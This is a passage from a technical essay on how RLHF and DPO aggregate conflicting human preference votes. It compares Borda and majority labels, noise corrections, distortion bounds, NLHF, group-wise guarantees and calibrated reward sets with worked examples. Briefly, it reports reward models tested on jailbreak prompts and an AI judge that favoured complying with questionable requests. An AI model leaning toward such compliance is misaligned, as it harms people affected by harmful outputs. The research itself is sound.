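Suppose A is a long answer, B a medium one and C a short one. Sixty percent of the population like detail and rank them A, B, C. The other 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone votes sincerely and carefully.

| Comparison | Actual vote share | Majority label | Share predicted after training on individual votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% prefer A | A | 42% prefer A |
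| A or C | 60% prefer A | A | 78% prefer A |
| B or C | 100% prefer B | B | 82% prefer B |

The Borda scores are 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for A, 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 for B and 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 for C. A reward model trained on individual votes therefore scores B highest, although 60% of people prefer A to B. With majority labels, each win counts as a full point, so A comes first with 2 points, followed by B with 1 and C with 0.

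The model's prediction that only 42% prefer A to B is wrong, and more votes wouldn't correct it. B's unanimous wins over C raise B's score, which the model also uses to compare B with A.

Either winner is defensible. A is the first choice of 60% of people and the last choice of everyone else, while B is everyone's first or second choice. Measured against the population majority, the mismatch rate is 0% for the majority labels and 26.7% for the individual votes, so a developer who compared certificates would pick the majority labels. But none of the votes is a mistake, and picking the labels with the lower rate means choosing A over B as the alignment target, which is what the trained system should satisfy.

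### The effect of the other responses

Although nobody ranks C first, its inclusion determines the winner. If the developer had collected votes only on A and B, A would have won under either method.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that the ranking also depends on how often each response appears in the data. The paper studies direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. DPO implicitly scores a response as β times the logarithm of how much more likely the response has become since training began, where β is a constant set by the developer. These scores also rank responses by Borda count, but with each rival weighted by its frequency in the data. In the example above, if A and B appear equally often, A wins when C makes up less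 than 20% of the sampled responses, and B wins when C makes up more.

Even a small change in how often each response appears in the data can change the ranking. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two equally large groups disagree about the best of three responses, and raising the third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. They also analysed a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider buying an electric car, with four possible answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". With equal sampling, the Borda count put the third answer first, although each political group ranked it only second or third. A moderate change in the sampling put a different answer first. The exercise was hypothetical and used preferences estimated from answers to a question the researchers had selected, but it shows that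 the problem can arise with realistic opinions.

A developer can change the alignment target by changing which model generates the alternatives. An audit of the labels wouldn't detect this, because every label could accurately record someone's preference.

Borda counts also give annotators a reason to vote insincerely, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If slightly more than a third of the people who like detail claimed to prefer C to B, B's score would drop below 1.2 and A would win. Hired contractors rarely know enough about other people's votes to do this. Insincere voting is more plausible on a public voting site where a company's supporters can coordinate.

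### The case for majority labels

A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others, as A is in the example. A method is Condorcet consistent if it always ranks such a response first. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that replacing the votes on each comparison with the majority's choice before training the reward model can make the method Condorcet consistent.

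Their proof relies on the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many rivals each one beats. With majority labels, every vote share in the equation above becomes 0 or 1, so the Borda score becomes a count of wins. A Condorcet winner beats every rival, so it has the highest count. The method also always ranks a response first if more than half of people rank it first, and ranks one response above another if everyone prefers the first to the second.

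This makes the target more stable. In the example, A would win no matter how often the developer sampled C, and adding another response that loses to A would not change the result. If majority preferences form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), there is no Condorcet winner and the guarantee doesn't apply.

Xiao and colleagues also use this result to explain why RLHF works well in practice. Most developers pay only one person to label each comparison, so every recorded vote share is already 0 or 1, and ordinary training is Condorcet consistent without any change. However, the theorem defines the winner by the recorded labels, and the population's winner may be different. Suppose a different randomly chosen person labels each pair in the example. A wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time, B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining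 24% of the time.

A real reward model also learns from thousands of prompts at once. If the same split between long, medium and short answers recurs across them, single votes add up to the original 60% and 100% shares, and the model again learns to prefer medium answers. Training on the majority vote of three random people could still produce the same target, because that majority would choose A over B 64.8% of the time, which gives Borda scores of 1.30 for A and 1.35 for B. With panels of five, the majority would choose A over B 68.3% of the time, and A would win by 1.37 to 1.32.

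### The case against majority labels

A majority label is the same whether raters split 60–40 or agree unanimously. Xiao and colleagues raise this objection themselves. If three people in five prefer one response and the model always gives it, the model's output doesn't reflect the other two people's preference. They suggest a property called preference matching, under which the model would give the two responses 60% and 40% of the time, in proportion to their support. Reward models trained on individual votes have this property when one score per response can reproduce all the vote shares. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* makes the related criticism that RLHF may present the values of most raters as universal.

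If the model doesn't know who is asking, preference matching satisfies people less often than always giving the majority's response. The majority's response would satisfy a random person 60% of the time, while matching the shares would do so only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, because the model would often give people the response that the other group prefers. However, members of the minority would get their preferred response 40% of the time instead of never. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much each group minds getting the other group's response, which votes don't measure.

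A developer doesn't have to choose between the Borda and Copeland rankings before collecting data. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that both can be calculated from vote shares alone. A developer who keeps the individual votes could train a model to predict the vote share for each pair and apply either rule afterwards. Borda scores can't be calculated if the developer keeps only the majority labels.

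### Treating dissent as noise

Another option is to correct the votes for errors during training. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that random errors flip each true preference with probability ε, which is less than one half. Let L(w, l) be the ordinary DPO loss when the label names w as the winner and l as the loser. Their loss is

L_robust = [(1 − ε) × L(w, l) − ε × L(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε)

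The second term subtracts part of the loss that the opposite label would have given. Suppose w is truly better. The label is right with probability 1 − ε and flipped with probability ε. When we average over these two cases, the L(l, w) terms cancel, leaving [(1 − ε)² − ε²] × L(w, l) / (1 − 2ε), which equals L(w, l). On average, the model trains as though every label were right.

If a share s of the votes goes to A, training on this loss has the same average effect as ordinary training with a vote share of

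(s − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

This is the correction used earlier to adjust an audit for an imperfect reference. If a developer treats a 70–30 split as 30% noise, the corrected share preferring A is 0.4 / 0.4, or 100%. This is correct for the 250 split comparisons in the random-slips version of the worked example, but in the two-groups version it counts the preferences of the 30% of people who prefer B as errors.

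A common alternative is label smoothing, which adds ε × L(l, w) to (1 − ε) × L(w, l) instead of subtracting it. This moves the target towards 50%, the opposite direction from robust DPO:

| Training method | Target when 95% prefer A | When 70% do | When 55% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual votes | 95% | 70% | 55% |
| Population-majority labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Label smoothing with ε = 30% | 68% | 58% | 52% |
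| Robust DPO with ε = 30% | Over 100% | 100% | 62.5% |

The model can't reach a target over 100%, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows. Such a target also indicates that ε is too high for those comparisons, since a 30% flip rate can't produce a 95% vote share.

### When the correction is justified

The correction is reasonable for checkable comparisons if the developer has measured how often annotators get them wrong. It can also be reasonable for matters of taste if the developer has measured slips by asking the same people twice. Correcting a 70% share for A at the slip rate of roughly 15% estimated earlier gives 79%, leaving 21% of people who prefer B. The same rate would turn a 95% share into an impossible 114%, so the developer would need a lower rate for clear comparisons.

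Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the developer knows ε, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation, choosing a value by its performance on held-out data. This is a risky way to separate labeling mistakes from real disagreement, because their model also allows true preferences to be divided, and a real 70–30 split produces the same pattern of held-out votes as 30% noise.

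Even when the assumption holds, correcting for noise requires more data. The paper's bound on the trained model's error is proportional to √(d/n) / (1 − 2ε), where d is the number of parameters, n is the number of labels and ε is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 30%, the bound is 2.5 times as large as with clean labels, so it takes 6.25 times as many labels to bring it back down. The theorem covers a simplified language model in which training changes only the last layer. In experiments on film-review sentiment and on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, robust DPO performed better than ordinary DPO and label smoothing. The noise in those tests came from randomly flipped labels, so the tests met the method's main assumption by design.

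### What generalization guarantees assume

Some theorems show that training can succeed without any correction. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) bounds how often a trained model will rank the wrong response first on new data. The bound holds for DPO and several similar methods over the limited number of training steps developers usually take.

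The analysis assumes that the prompts fall into two clusters in the model's internal representation. In each cluster, one answer is always preferred, and random flips then corrupt some of the labels. If the clusters are far enough apart and there are enough labels, the model's error rate on clean labels stays near zero until the flip rate gets close to 50%. Intuitively, true labels still outnumber flipped ones in each cluster, so training still moves the model in the right direction overall. When the clusters overlap more, the model needs many more labels.

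Im and Li also analyse a second kind of noise, in which labels become more random as the responses get closer in quality. They still assume a single true reward function behind all the labels.

On the 250 split comparisons in the two-groups version, labels from randomly chosen people look exactly like labels with a 30% flip rate. If a large dataset of such comparisons met the other conditions, the theorem would guarantee that the model picks the option the larger group prefers almost every time, because training would overcome the smaller group's preferences as noise. The guarantee would be correct, but measured against the smaller group's preferences, the model's error rate on these comparisons would be close to 100%.

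### Reward models on contested comparisons

In principle, a reward model trained on individual votes can show disagreement by giving two responses similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested whether real ones do. They trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on the two datasets whose disagreements they had categorised. Some of the models learned from majority labels and others from every vote. The researchers then measured the average probability that each model gave to its own preferred response on new comparisons:

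| Type of comparison | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Annotators agreed on a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Preferences diverged | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Some annotators significantly preferred each response | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

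The models were about as confident when preferences diverged as when annotators agreed. Training on all votes made them less confident overall but hardly helped them distinguish the two cases. Some confidence is appropriate when preferences diverge, since a three-to-one vote still favours one response, but a model that had learned the vote shares should be noticeably less confident there. In MultiPref, the models were most confident on the comparisons with the strongest disagreement.

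AI judges have the same problem. With a standard judging prompt, an AI judge picked a winner on 73.8% of MultiPref's diverging comparisons and on 73.1% of those where people agreed. When annotators disagreed about whether complying with a questionable request was better than refusing it, the judge chose the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. On ambiguous prompts, its scores averaged 8.48 out of 10 for responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 for responses that asked for clarification. A developer who trained on this judge's labels would adopt its preferences on questions that divide people.

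### Predicting a distribution of scores

A reward model can instead predict a range of scores for each response. Zhang and colleagues trained models to output a mean and a variance, and used these to predict what fraction of annotators would call a pair of responses a tie, prefer one slightly or prefer it significantly. For HelpSteer2, they also tried predicting how many annotators would give a response each rating from 1 to 5.

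Each model's AUROC measures how well it identified divisive comparisons. It is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen divisive comparison as more divisive than a randomly chosen one that isn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The ordinary reward models trained on these datasets scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. The best distributional models scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2, an improvement of about 0.16 on each. On MultiPref this improvement did not reduce accuracy, which was 66.4%, compared with 66.3% for the ordinary model trained on majority labels. But an AUROC of 0.65 is low. A developer who used these models to filter out contested comparisons would miss many of them and discard many others unnecessarily.

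Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier used distributions to deal with a conflict between two instructions. They combined comparisons labeled for helpfulness with others labeled for harmlessness, without marking which was which. They tested reward models on 187 pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels.

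Predicting a distribution did not improve the results by itself. When the researchers ranked responses by their average predicted score, the rate rose to between 30.5% and 32.1%. When they ranked responses by a score near the bottom of the predicted range, which penalises any response with some strongly unfavourable labels, the rate fell to 13.4% with the better of two methods. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The gain in safety therefore came from the cautious ranking rule, which reflects a choice about how much weight to give objections.

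### From scores to a model's answers

Even if the reward model reproduces the vote shares perfectly, the language model may not. In theory, the probability of a response after RLHF is proportional to

starting probability × exp(r / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose that two responses start out equally likely and people prefer the first by 60 to 40. With β = 1, the trained model gives them 60% and 40% of the time, as preference matching requires. With β = 0.1, it gives the first response 98.3% of the time. A weaker penalty thus turns a modest majority into near-certainty, although the labels and the reward model haven't changed.

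According to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), many researchers have measured whether language models reflect the range of human values, but few have trained a model's answers to match that range.

### How the choice affects trained models

The most direct experiment on handling disagreement comes from Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to gender-related prompts on five-point scales. An average of 3.1 people rated each of 1,761 responses, and they gave differing ratings about 85% of the time. The researchers then prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways, used DPO to train seven language models on each version, and measured how much the toxicity of the models' answers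 changed:

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. The researchers conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives.

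The amount of data could explain part of this. There are 5,475 ratings in total, but raters fully agreed on only about 260 responses, so the weak result for full agreement is unsurprising. Comparing averaging with majority voting is more informative, because both start from the same responses and produce at most one rating for each. Averaging did much better. But three people using a five-point scale can easily give three different ratings, leaving no majority. Dropping those responses or breaking the tie arbitrarily would weaken the majority version even if minority opinions contained no special information.

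The number of points on the scale mattered too. Reducing the five-point ratings to "toxic" or "not toxic" and leaving out neutral ones shrank the improvement from −0.242 to −0.198. The choice of raters had a smaller effect. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's.

Ali and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, score the toxicity of the answers, and it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. These scores give a single standard for comparing the five methods, and by that standard the treatment of disagreement clearly changed the models' behaviour. The researchers didn't ask the people whose ratings majority voting would have discarded to rate the trained models, so we don't know whether those people were any happier with the answers.

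## Guarantees about people's welfare

A vote records which of two responses a person prefers, but not how much the difference matters to them. Even a complete and accurate set of votes can therefore leave open which response would be better for people on average. Suppose that 60% of people value response A at 0.6 and response B at 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone votes for the response they value more, A wins by 60 to 40. The average welfare from each response is

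A: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.36

B: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70

The label "A" matches the population majority, but giving everyone B would nearly double average welfare. If the 60% had cared a great deal and the 40% had been almost indifferent, the votes would have been the same, but A would have been the better choice. No method can distinguish these two cases using only such votes, so researchers have instead looked for limits on how much welfare a training method can lose.

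### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, divide the best average utility any policy could achieve by the average utility the trained policy achieves. A policy here is a set of probabilities for giving each response. If training produces A in the example, the ratio is 0.70 / 0.36, or 1.94. The distortion of a training method is the largest value this ratio can take across all possible populations.

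If people always vote for the response they value more, there is no upper limit. Changing the larger group's values from 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.002 and 0.001 leaves the votes as they were and raises the ratio to over 300. Gölz and colleagues avoid this by assuming that votes are noisy in an informative way. A person who values two responses at u(A) and u(B) chooses A with probability

σ(β × (u(A) − u(B)))

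This is the Bradley–Terry model applied to each individual. People's utilities can differ in any way, as long as they lie between 0 and 1. The constant β, which the paper calls a temperature, is the same for everyone, and a higher β means more consistent choices. The main results also assume unlimited votes and treat each prompt separately.

Allowing each person their own utilities is more realistic than fitting one Bradley–Terry model to everybody. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) examines 31 people's choices between snacks. If one typical person had made all the choices, KitKat would have been chosen over Fruit Snacks more than 83.9% of the time, based on the shares for other pairs. It was actually chosen 61.3% of the time.

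Under the individual model, people with stronger preferences vote more consistently. With β = 2, the 60% in the example would choose A only 55% of the time, while the 40% would choose B 88% of the time. B would win 62% of the votes. A would get a majority only if β were above about 16.

Some loss is still unavoidable. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person gives one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

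(β/2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

The proof uses a population whose votes carry no information about which response is best. With β = 2, suppose 11.6% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.1. Every comparison then splits 50–50, so a method can find the special response only by luck. Its average utility is 0.116, compared with 0.088 for each of the others, a ratio of 1.31.

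If each person gives several comparisons, a method might do better by using patterns in individuals' votes. But the limit still applies to most standard methods, including the two below.

### Nash learning and RLHF

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), or NLHF, treats training as a game between two policies instead of giving each response a score. A policy wins when people prefer its response, and the solution is a policy that wins at least half the time against any other. If one response beats every rival, NLHF always gives that response. If three responses beat one another in a cycle by equal margins, it gives each a third of the time.

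Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF achieves the lowest possible distortion, even when a limit on KL divergence keeps it near the starting model. They also bound RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in their analysis and rank responses by Borda count. Without a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of NLHF's:

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Distortion of NLHF | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit |
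|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.595 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

A factor of 1.31 means people get at least 76% of the best achievable average utility, and a factor of 2.34 means at least 43%. The guarantee gets weaker as people choose more consistently, because their votes then contain less information about how much they care.

RLHF can do much worse with a KL limit. Suppose β is 4.6 and there are three responses. X is worth 0.2 to 96% of people, Y is worth 1 to the other 4%, and Z is worth 1 to the same 96% who value X. All other values are zero. X gets 69% of the votes against Y, but Y does slightly better against Z, with 4.9% of the votes to X's 4.4%. If Z makes up 98% of the responses that annotators see, and X and Y make up 1% each, X and Y are mostly compared with Z, so the reward model scores Y above X.

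This does no harm if the trained model can give Z, the best response. But if the starting model almost never produces Z and the KL limit keeps it that way, only X and Y are left, and RLHF favors Y, with an average utility of 0.04, over X, with 0.19. Gölz and colleagues prove that this kind of loss can grow exponentially with β. The loss has no upper limit if developers don't choose the two responses in each comparison independently.

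Oko, Ulichney and colleagues are more favourable to RLHF in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses in the preference data and those the starting model produces, as with Z. If the developer draws the comparisons from the starting model and caps the reward model's scores, RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to β, as NLHF's does. A mismatch causes moderate loss unless it is extreme. Developers can therefore largely avoid RLHF's poor worst case, although a dataset that pools answers from many models will usually have some mismatch.

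Neither method solves the opening example when people always choose their favourite. Both give A, because A has a majority.

### A guarantee for each named group

The population average can be good even when the outcome for one group is bad. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to every group on a list that the developer writes before training. The groups can overlap. The system needs each user's group memberships and can respond differently to users in different groups.

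If the groups didn't overlap, the developer could run NLHF separately on each one. A woman under 30 belongs to two groups, though, and can get only one response. Training separately on every combination of K groups could require up to 2^K models. Brodkey and colleagues' method, GLHF, keeps one policy and one weight per group instead:

1. When a user arrives, mix the policies of the user's groups according to their weights.
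2. Show the user two responses and record the choice.
3. Move the policy of each of those groups towards the winner, and give more weight to groups whose policies did better than the mixture.
4. After training, average the mixtures from all the rounds.

The result comes with a certificate that, within each named group, no fixed policy under the same KL limit is much preferred to the trained policy. A fixed policy is one that gives everyone the same probabilities of each response. If members of the group compared its responses with the trained policy's, its chance of winning would exceed its chance of losing by at most ε on average. This certificate requires no assumption about how votes relate to utilities.

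### From the certificate to welfare

The step to welfare does need the individual Bradley–Terry model. Consider a group member who values the trained policy's response at u and the fixed policy's response at v. The curve σ is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4. Let ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2) / β, which is the slope of the straight line joining the curve's values at 0 and β. Then

2σ(β(u − v)) − 1 ≤ 2β(u/4 − ℓv)

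The left-hand side is the probability that the trained policy's response wins minus the probability that it loses. Now average over the group and let the fixed policy be the best one for that group. If W is the group's average welfare under the trained policy and W* is its welfare under that best fixed policy, the certificate implies

−ε ≤ 2β(W/4 − ℓW*)

which rearranges to

W ≥ 4ℓW* − 2ε/β

With β = 2, this is W ≥ 0.76W* − ε. As ε goes to zero, W*/W is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals (β/2)(e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1), or about 1.31 when β = 2. The proof for NLHF is the same, with everyone in one group.

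A group whose members want the same thing gets a much better guarantee. Brodkey and colleagues prove that the loss shrinks towards zero as the group's best fixed policy gets closer to giving every member their favourite. In the opening example, naming the 60% and the 40% as groups would let the system give A to the first and B to the second. Average welfare would be 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.76, which is higher than if everyone got B.

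The proven value of ε shrinks slowly as comparisons are added. With four responses, six groups and about 3,000 voters, the formula gives an ε of about 1.24 at 95% confidence for a group containing half the voters. An ε above 1 guarantees nothing, because the difference between winning and losing can't exceed 1. Reducing ε to 0.1 would take about 190,000 comparisons from that group, all on one prompt.

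Auditing the finished policy would take far less work. The developer could show members of the group the policy's response alongside each of the four fixed responses. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 3,500 new comparisons would bound the largest advantage of any fixed policy to within 0.1 of the largest observed advantage.

### The coffee experiment

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They treated the ratings as utilities and generated one comparison from each person in the training data. The learning methods saw the comparisons and group memberships but not the ratings. The six overlapping groups were everyone, plus groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. For each run, the researchers took the highest distortion in any group, measured on people left out of training, then averaged over runs:

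| Method | Worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| GLHF with all six groups | 1.08 |
| Serving the four coffees at random, with no training | 1.12 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 |
| NLHF | 1.28 |

NLHF raised average welfare in the population but lowered it in several groups, so random serving beat it on this measure. Group information helped, although the improvement over random serving was small.

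The main test assumed that people always choose the coffee they rated higher, which makes β infinite, so the theory gave no guarantee. With β = 4, which the theory covers, the figures were 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF. The researchers also used a reserved sample of the ratings to help choose the groups. A developer who chose groups without such information might see a smaller benefit.

A second study was closer to chatbot use but involved no people. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" as each of 16 personas. Worst-group distortion was 1.07 for GLHF, 1.36 for NLHF and 1.74 for choosing an answer at random. Two of the six answers were factually wrong, which partly explains why random choice did so badly.

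### Reward functions calibrated to vote shares

Another approach does not require named groups. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward functions and give each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that score the first response higher equals the share of people who prefer it.

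A weighted set of reward functions can represent votes that a single score can't. In the earlier example with long, medium and short answers, two reward functions, one for each group's ranking, reproduce every vote share exactly when weighted 60% and 40%.

A small set of reward functions is enough for a good approximation. If we drew k people at random and used their preferences as the reward functions, the expected squared error on any pair would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 functions, the bound is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gap of about ten percentage points. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so Halpern and colleagues add one reward model at a time, training each to correct the remaining error.

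On four datasets, sets of two to four models often matched the vote shares better than any single model could if it always assigned 100% to one response. That benchmark is easy to beat. In the worked example of 1,000 comparisons, predicting an 80% vote share for the more popular response every time would cut the squared error from 0.054 to 0.025. A better test would compare the sets with a single model that predicts vote shares.

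Calibration also doesn't guarantee that each reward function represents real people. Suppose 30% of people prefer the short answer in comparisons that test length, and 30% prefer the formal answer in separate comparisons that test formality. The vote shares are the same whether these are the same people or two separate groups. A calibrated set could therefore contain a function that gives higher rewards to short, formal answers even if nobody has both preferences. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that vote shares can't identify the true mix of preferences.

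The effect on welfare depends on how the developer uses the set. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users several answers, letting them pick the model that suits them, or drawing a model at random for each request. In the opening example, if people could pick, everyone would get their favourite, for an average of 0.76. A random draw, which is a form of preference matching, would give only 0.50. Halpern and colleagues also caution that on highly contested issues a neutral answer or a refusal may be better than mirroring the population.

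### The sign estimator

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) tries to recover the ranking of responses by average utility from ordinary votes. It shows that, at least when the differences between responses follow a normal distribution, standard reward training gives less influence to people whose choices are more consistent, so the people who care most can have the least influence.

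The method changes only the training loss. A reward function gains a point for every vote it matches and loses one for every vote it doesn't, however large the gap between the scores. The best function under this rule matches the majority on each pair wherever possible.

If people's differences are symmetric, the majority chooses the response with the higher average utility. Let t be the average of the first response's utility minus the second's, and suppose each person's difference is t + e, where e is as likely to be any given amount above zero as below it. If t is zero, everyone who leans one way has a counterpart who leans equally far the other way, and the vote splits evenly. A higher t makes everyone more likely to choose the first response, so it wins a majority exactly when t is positive.

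A normal distribution of tastes would meet this condition, but one in which a small group has a lot at stake would not. In the opening example, the gap in favour of A is 0.1 for 60% of people and −1 for the rest. If A wins the vote, the sign estimator picks A, even though B is better on average. The estimator also fails on an example that Aouad and colleagues use against standard training. If 70% of people gain 1 from an option and 30% lose 4, the average is a loss of 0.5, but under their model the option still gets about 52% of the votes.

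The sign estimator did well in a simulation that did not impose symmetry. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to imitate 200 real survey respondents on 43,834 pairs of answers, and took the average of the simulated people's utilities as the truth. The sign estimator ranked the two answers differently from that average on 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for standard training. It also beat a method that sorted people into clusters and used information about who cast each vote. These results suggest that symmetry was a reasonable approximation for everyday helpfulness questions, although simulated respondents may have fewer unusually strong preferences than real ones. The sign estimator also learns slowly. Its proven error bound falls with the cube root of the number of votes, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many votes.

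The table compares the average welfare that each method would produce in the opening example, with unlimited votes and no KL limit:

| Method | People always choose their favourite | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF, NLHF or the sign estimator | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Calibrated reward functions, one drawn at random per request | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| GLHF with the two groups named | 0.76 | 0.76 |

### Who names the groups

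GLHF does well in the table because the named groups match the disagreement exactly. Suppose instead that the developer names the age groups from the earlier example, where 40% of younger people and 20% of older people prefer short answers. With enough consistent votes, the system will give long answers to both age groups. Both certificates will be valid, even though three people in ten will always get the answer they like less. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if group membership reveals nothing about preferences, no method can improve on the worst-case factor.

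A developer can reduce this risk by naming many groups. Going from six groups to 600 only about doubles the number of comparisons the proof requires for a group of a given size. But halving a group's size doubles the total number of comparisons needed, so the proof is of little use to very small minorities. Groups based on users' own settings, such as a saved request for brief answers, probably match users' preferences better than demographic groups do.

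A welfare certificate can be similar for two groups that are treated very differently. It compares each group's welfare with what that group would get under its own best fixed policy, so a group with no good options can have a distortion of 1 even if its welfare is low. Publishing each group's mismatch rate as well would show how often its members would have preferred another response.

### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

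Average welfare makes sense only if a gain of 0.1 means the same for everyone. Suppose we rescale the opening example so that each person's less preferred response is worth 0 and their favourite is worth 1. Nobody's preferences have changed, but A now averages 0.60 and B averages 0.40. Which response has the highest average therefore depends on the scale, and we can't determine the right scale from votes if people always choose their favourite.

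Using a common β in the Bradley–Terry model means measuring how much people care by how consistently they choose, so a careful reader counts as caring more than a hasty one. If β in fact differs between people, someone with β = 10 and a utility gap of 0.1 and someone with β = 2 and a gap of 0.5 both choose their favourite 73% of the time, so their votes are indistinguishable.

*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes models that estimate a separate noise level for each annotator, but these rely on the assumption that everyone shares the same underlying scores. Without that assumption, the votes determine only the product of β and the utility gap. The proof of the welfare guarantee can be adapted to a range of temperatures, but the guarantee becomes weaker. If β varies between 1 and 4, the factor is 4.33, compared with 2.07 if β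 is 4 for everyone.

Developers could ask people directly how much they care. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) notes that annotators often find it hard to put a number on how good a response is, and instead collects how much they would pay for the response they prefer. That gives a common unit, but a dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one.

People may also exaggerate if stronger preferences count for more. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies rules under which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. One family of such rules reduces each person's report to a vote on each comparison, which again discards how strong each preference is.

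The same paper's method lets a developer state how much each person's utility counts and limit how much any group can lose compared with choosing at random. In the opening example, random choice gives the 60% an average of 0.55, and always giving B leaves them with 0.50. If no group may lose anything, the developer must choose at random, and average welfare is 0.53. Allowing a loss of 0.05 permits always giving B, which raises average welfare to 0.70. Stating the limit openly makes it easier for others to judge whether that trade-off is fair.

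### When choices are unstable

The Bradley–Terry model allows for inconsistent choices but treats all inconsistency as weak preference. This is right for people who have no settled preference and choose at random, because their votes cancel out, but wrong for someone who cares a great deal and reads in a hurry. Conversely, if the wording of a task consistently pushes people towards one response, the model will estimate a strong preference that nobody has.

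Removing a few bad annotators is unlikely to fix this. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in the PluriHarms ratings varied continuously from person to person, with no clear division between good and bad annotators. That variation also makes a common β less plausible.

The certificate about comparisons is more robust than the welfare guarantee because it holds whatever causes people's votes. But if a group's members would answer differently next week, the certificate describes only how they vote under the conditions in which the developer collected the data. The developer could repeat the audit later with new wording and the responses in a different order. If the policy still did well, that would be better evidence that it serves the group, though it would not show how much the members benefit.
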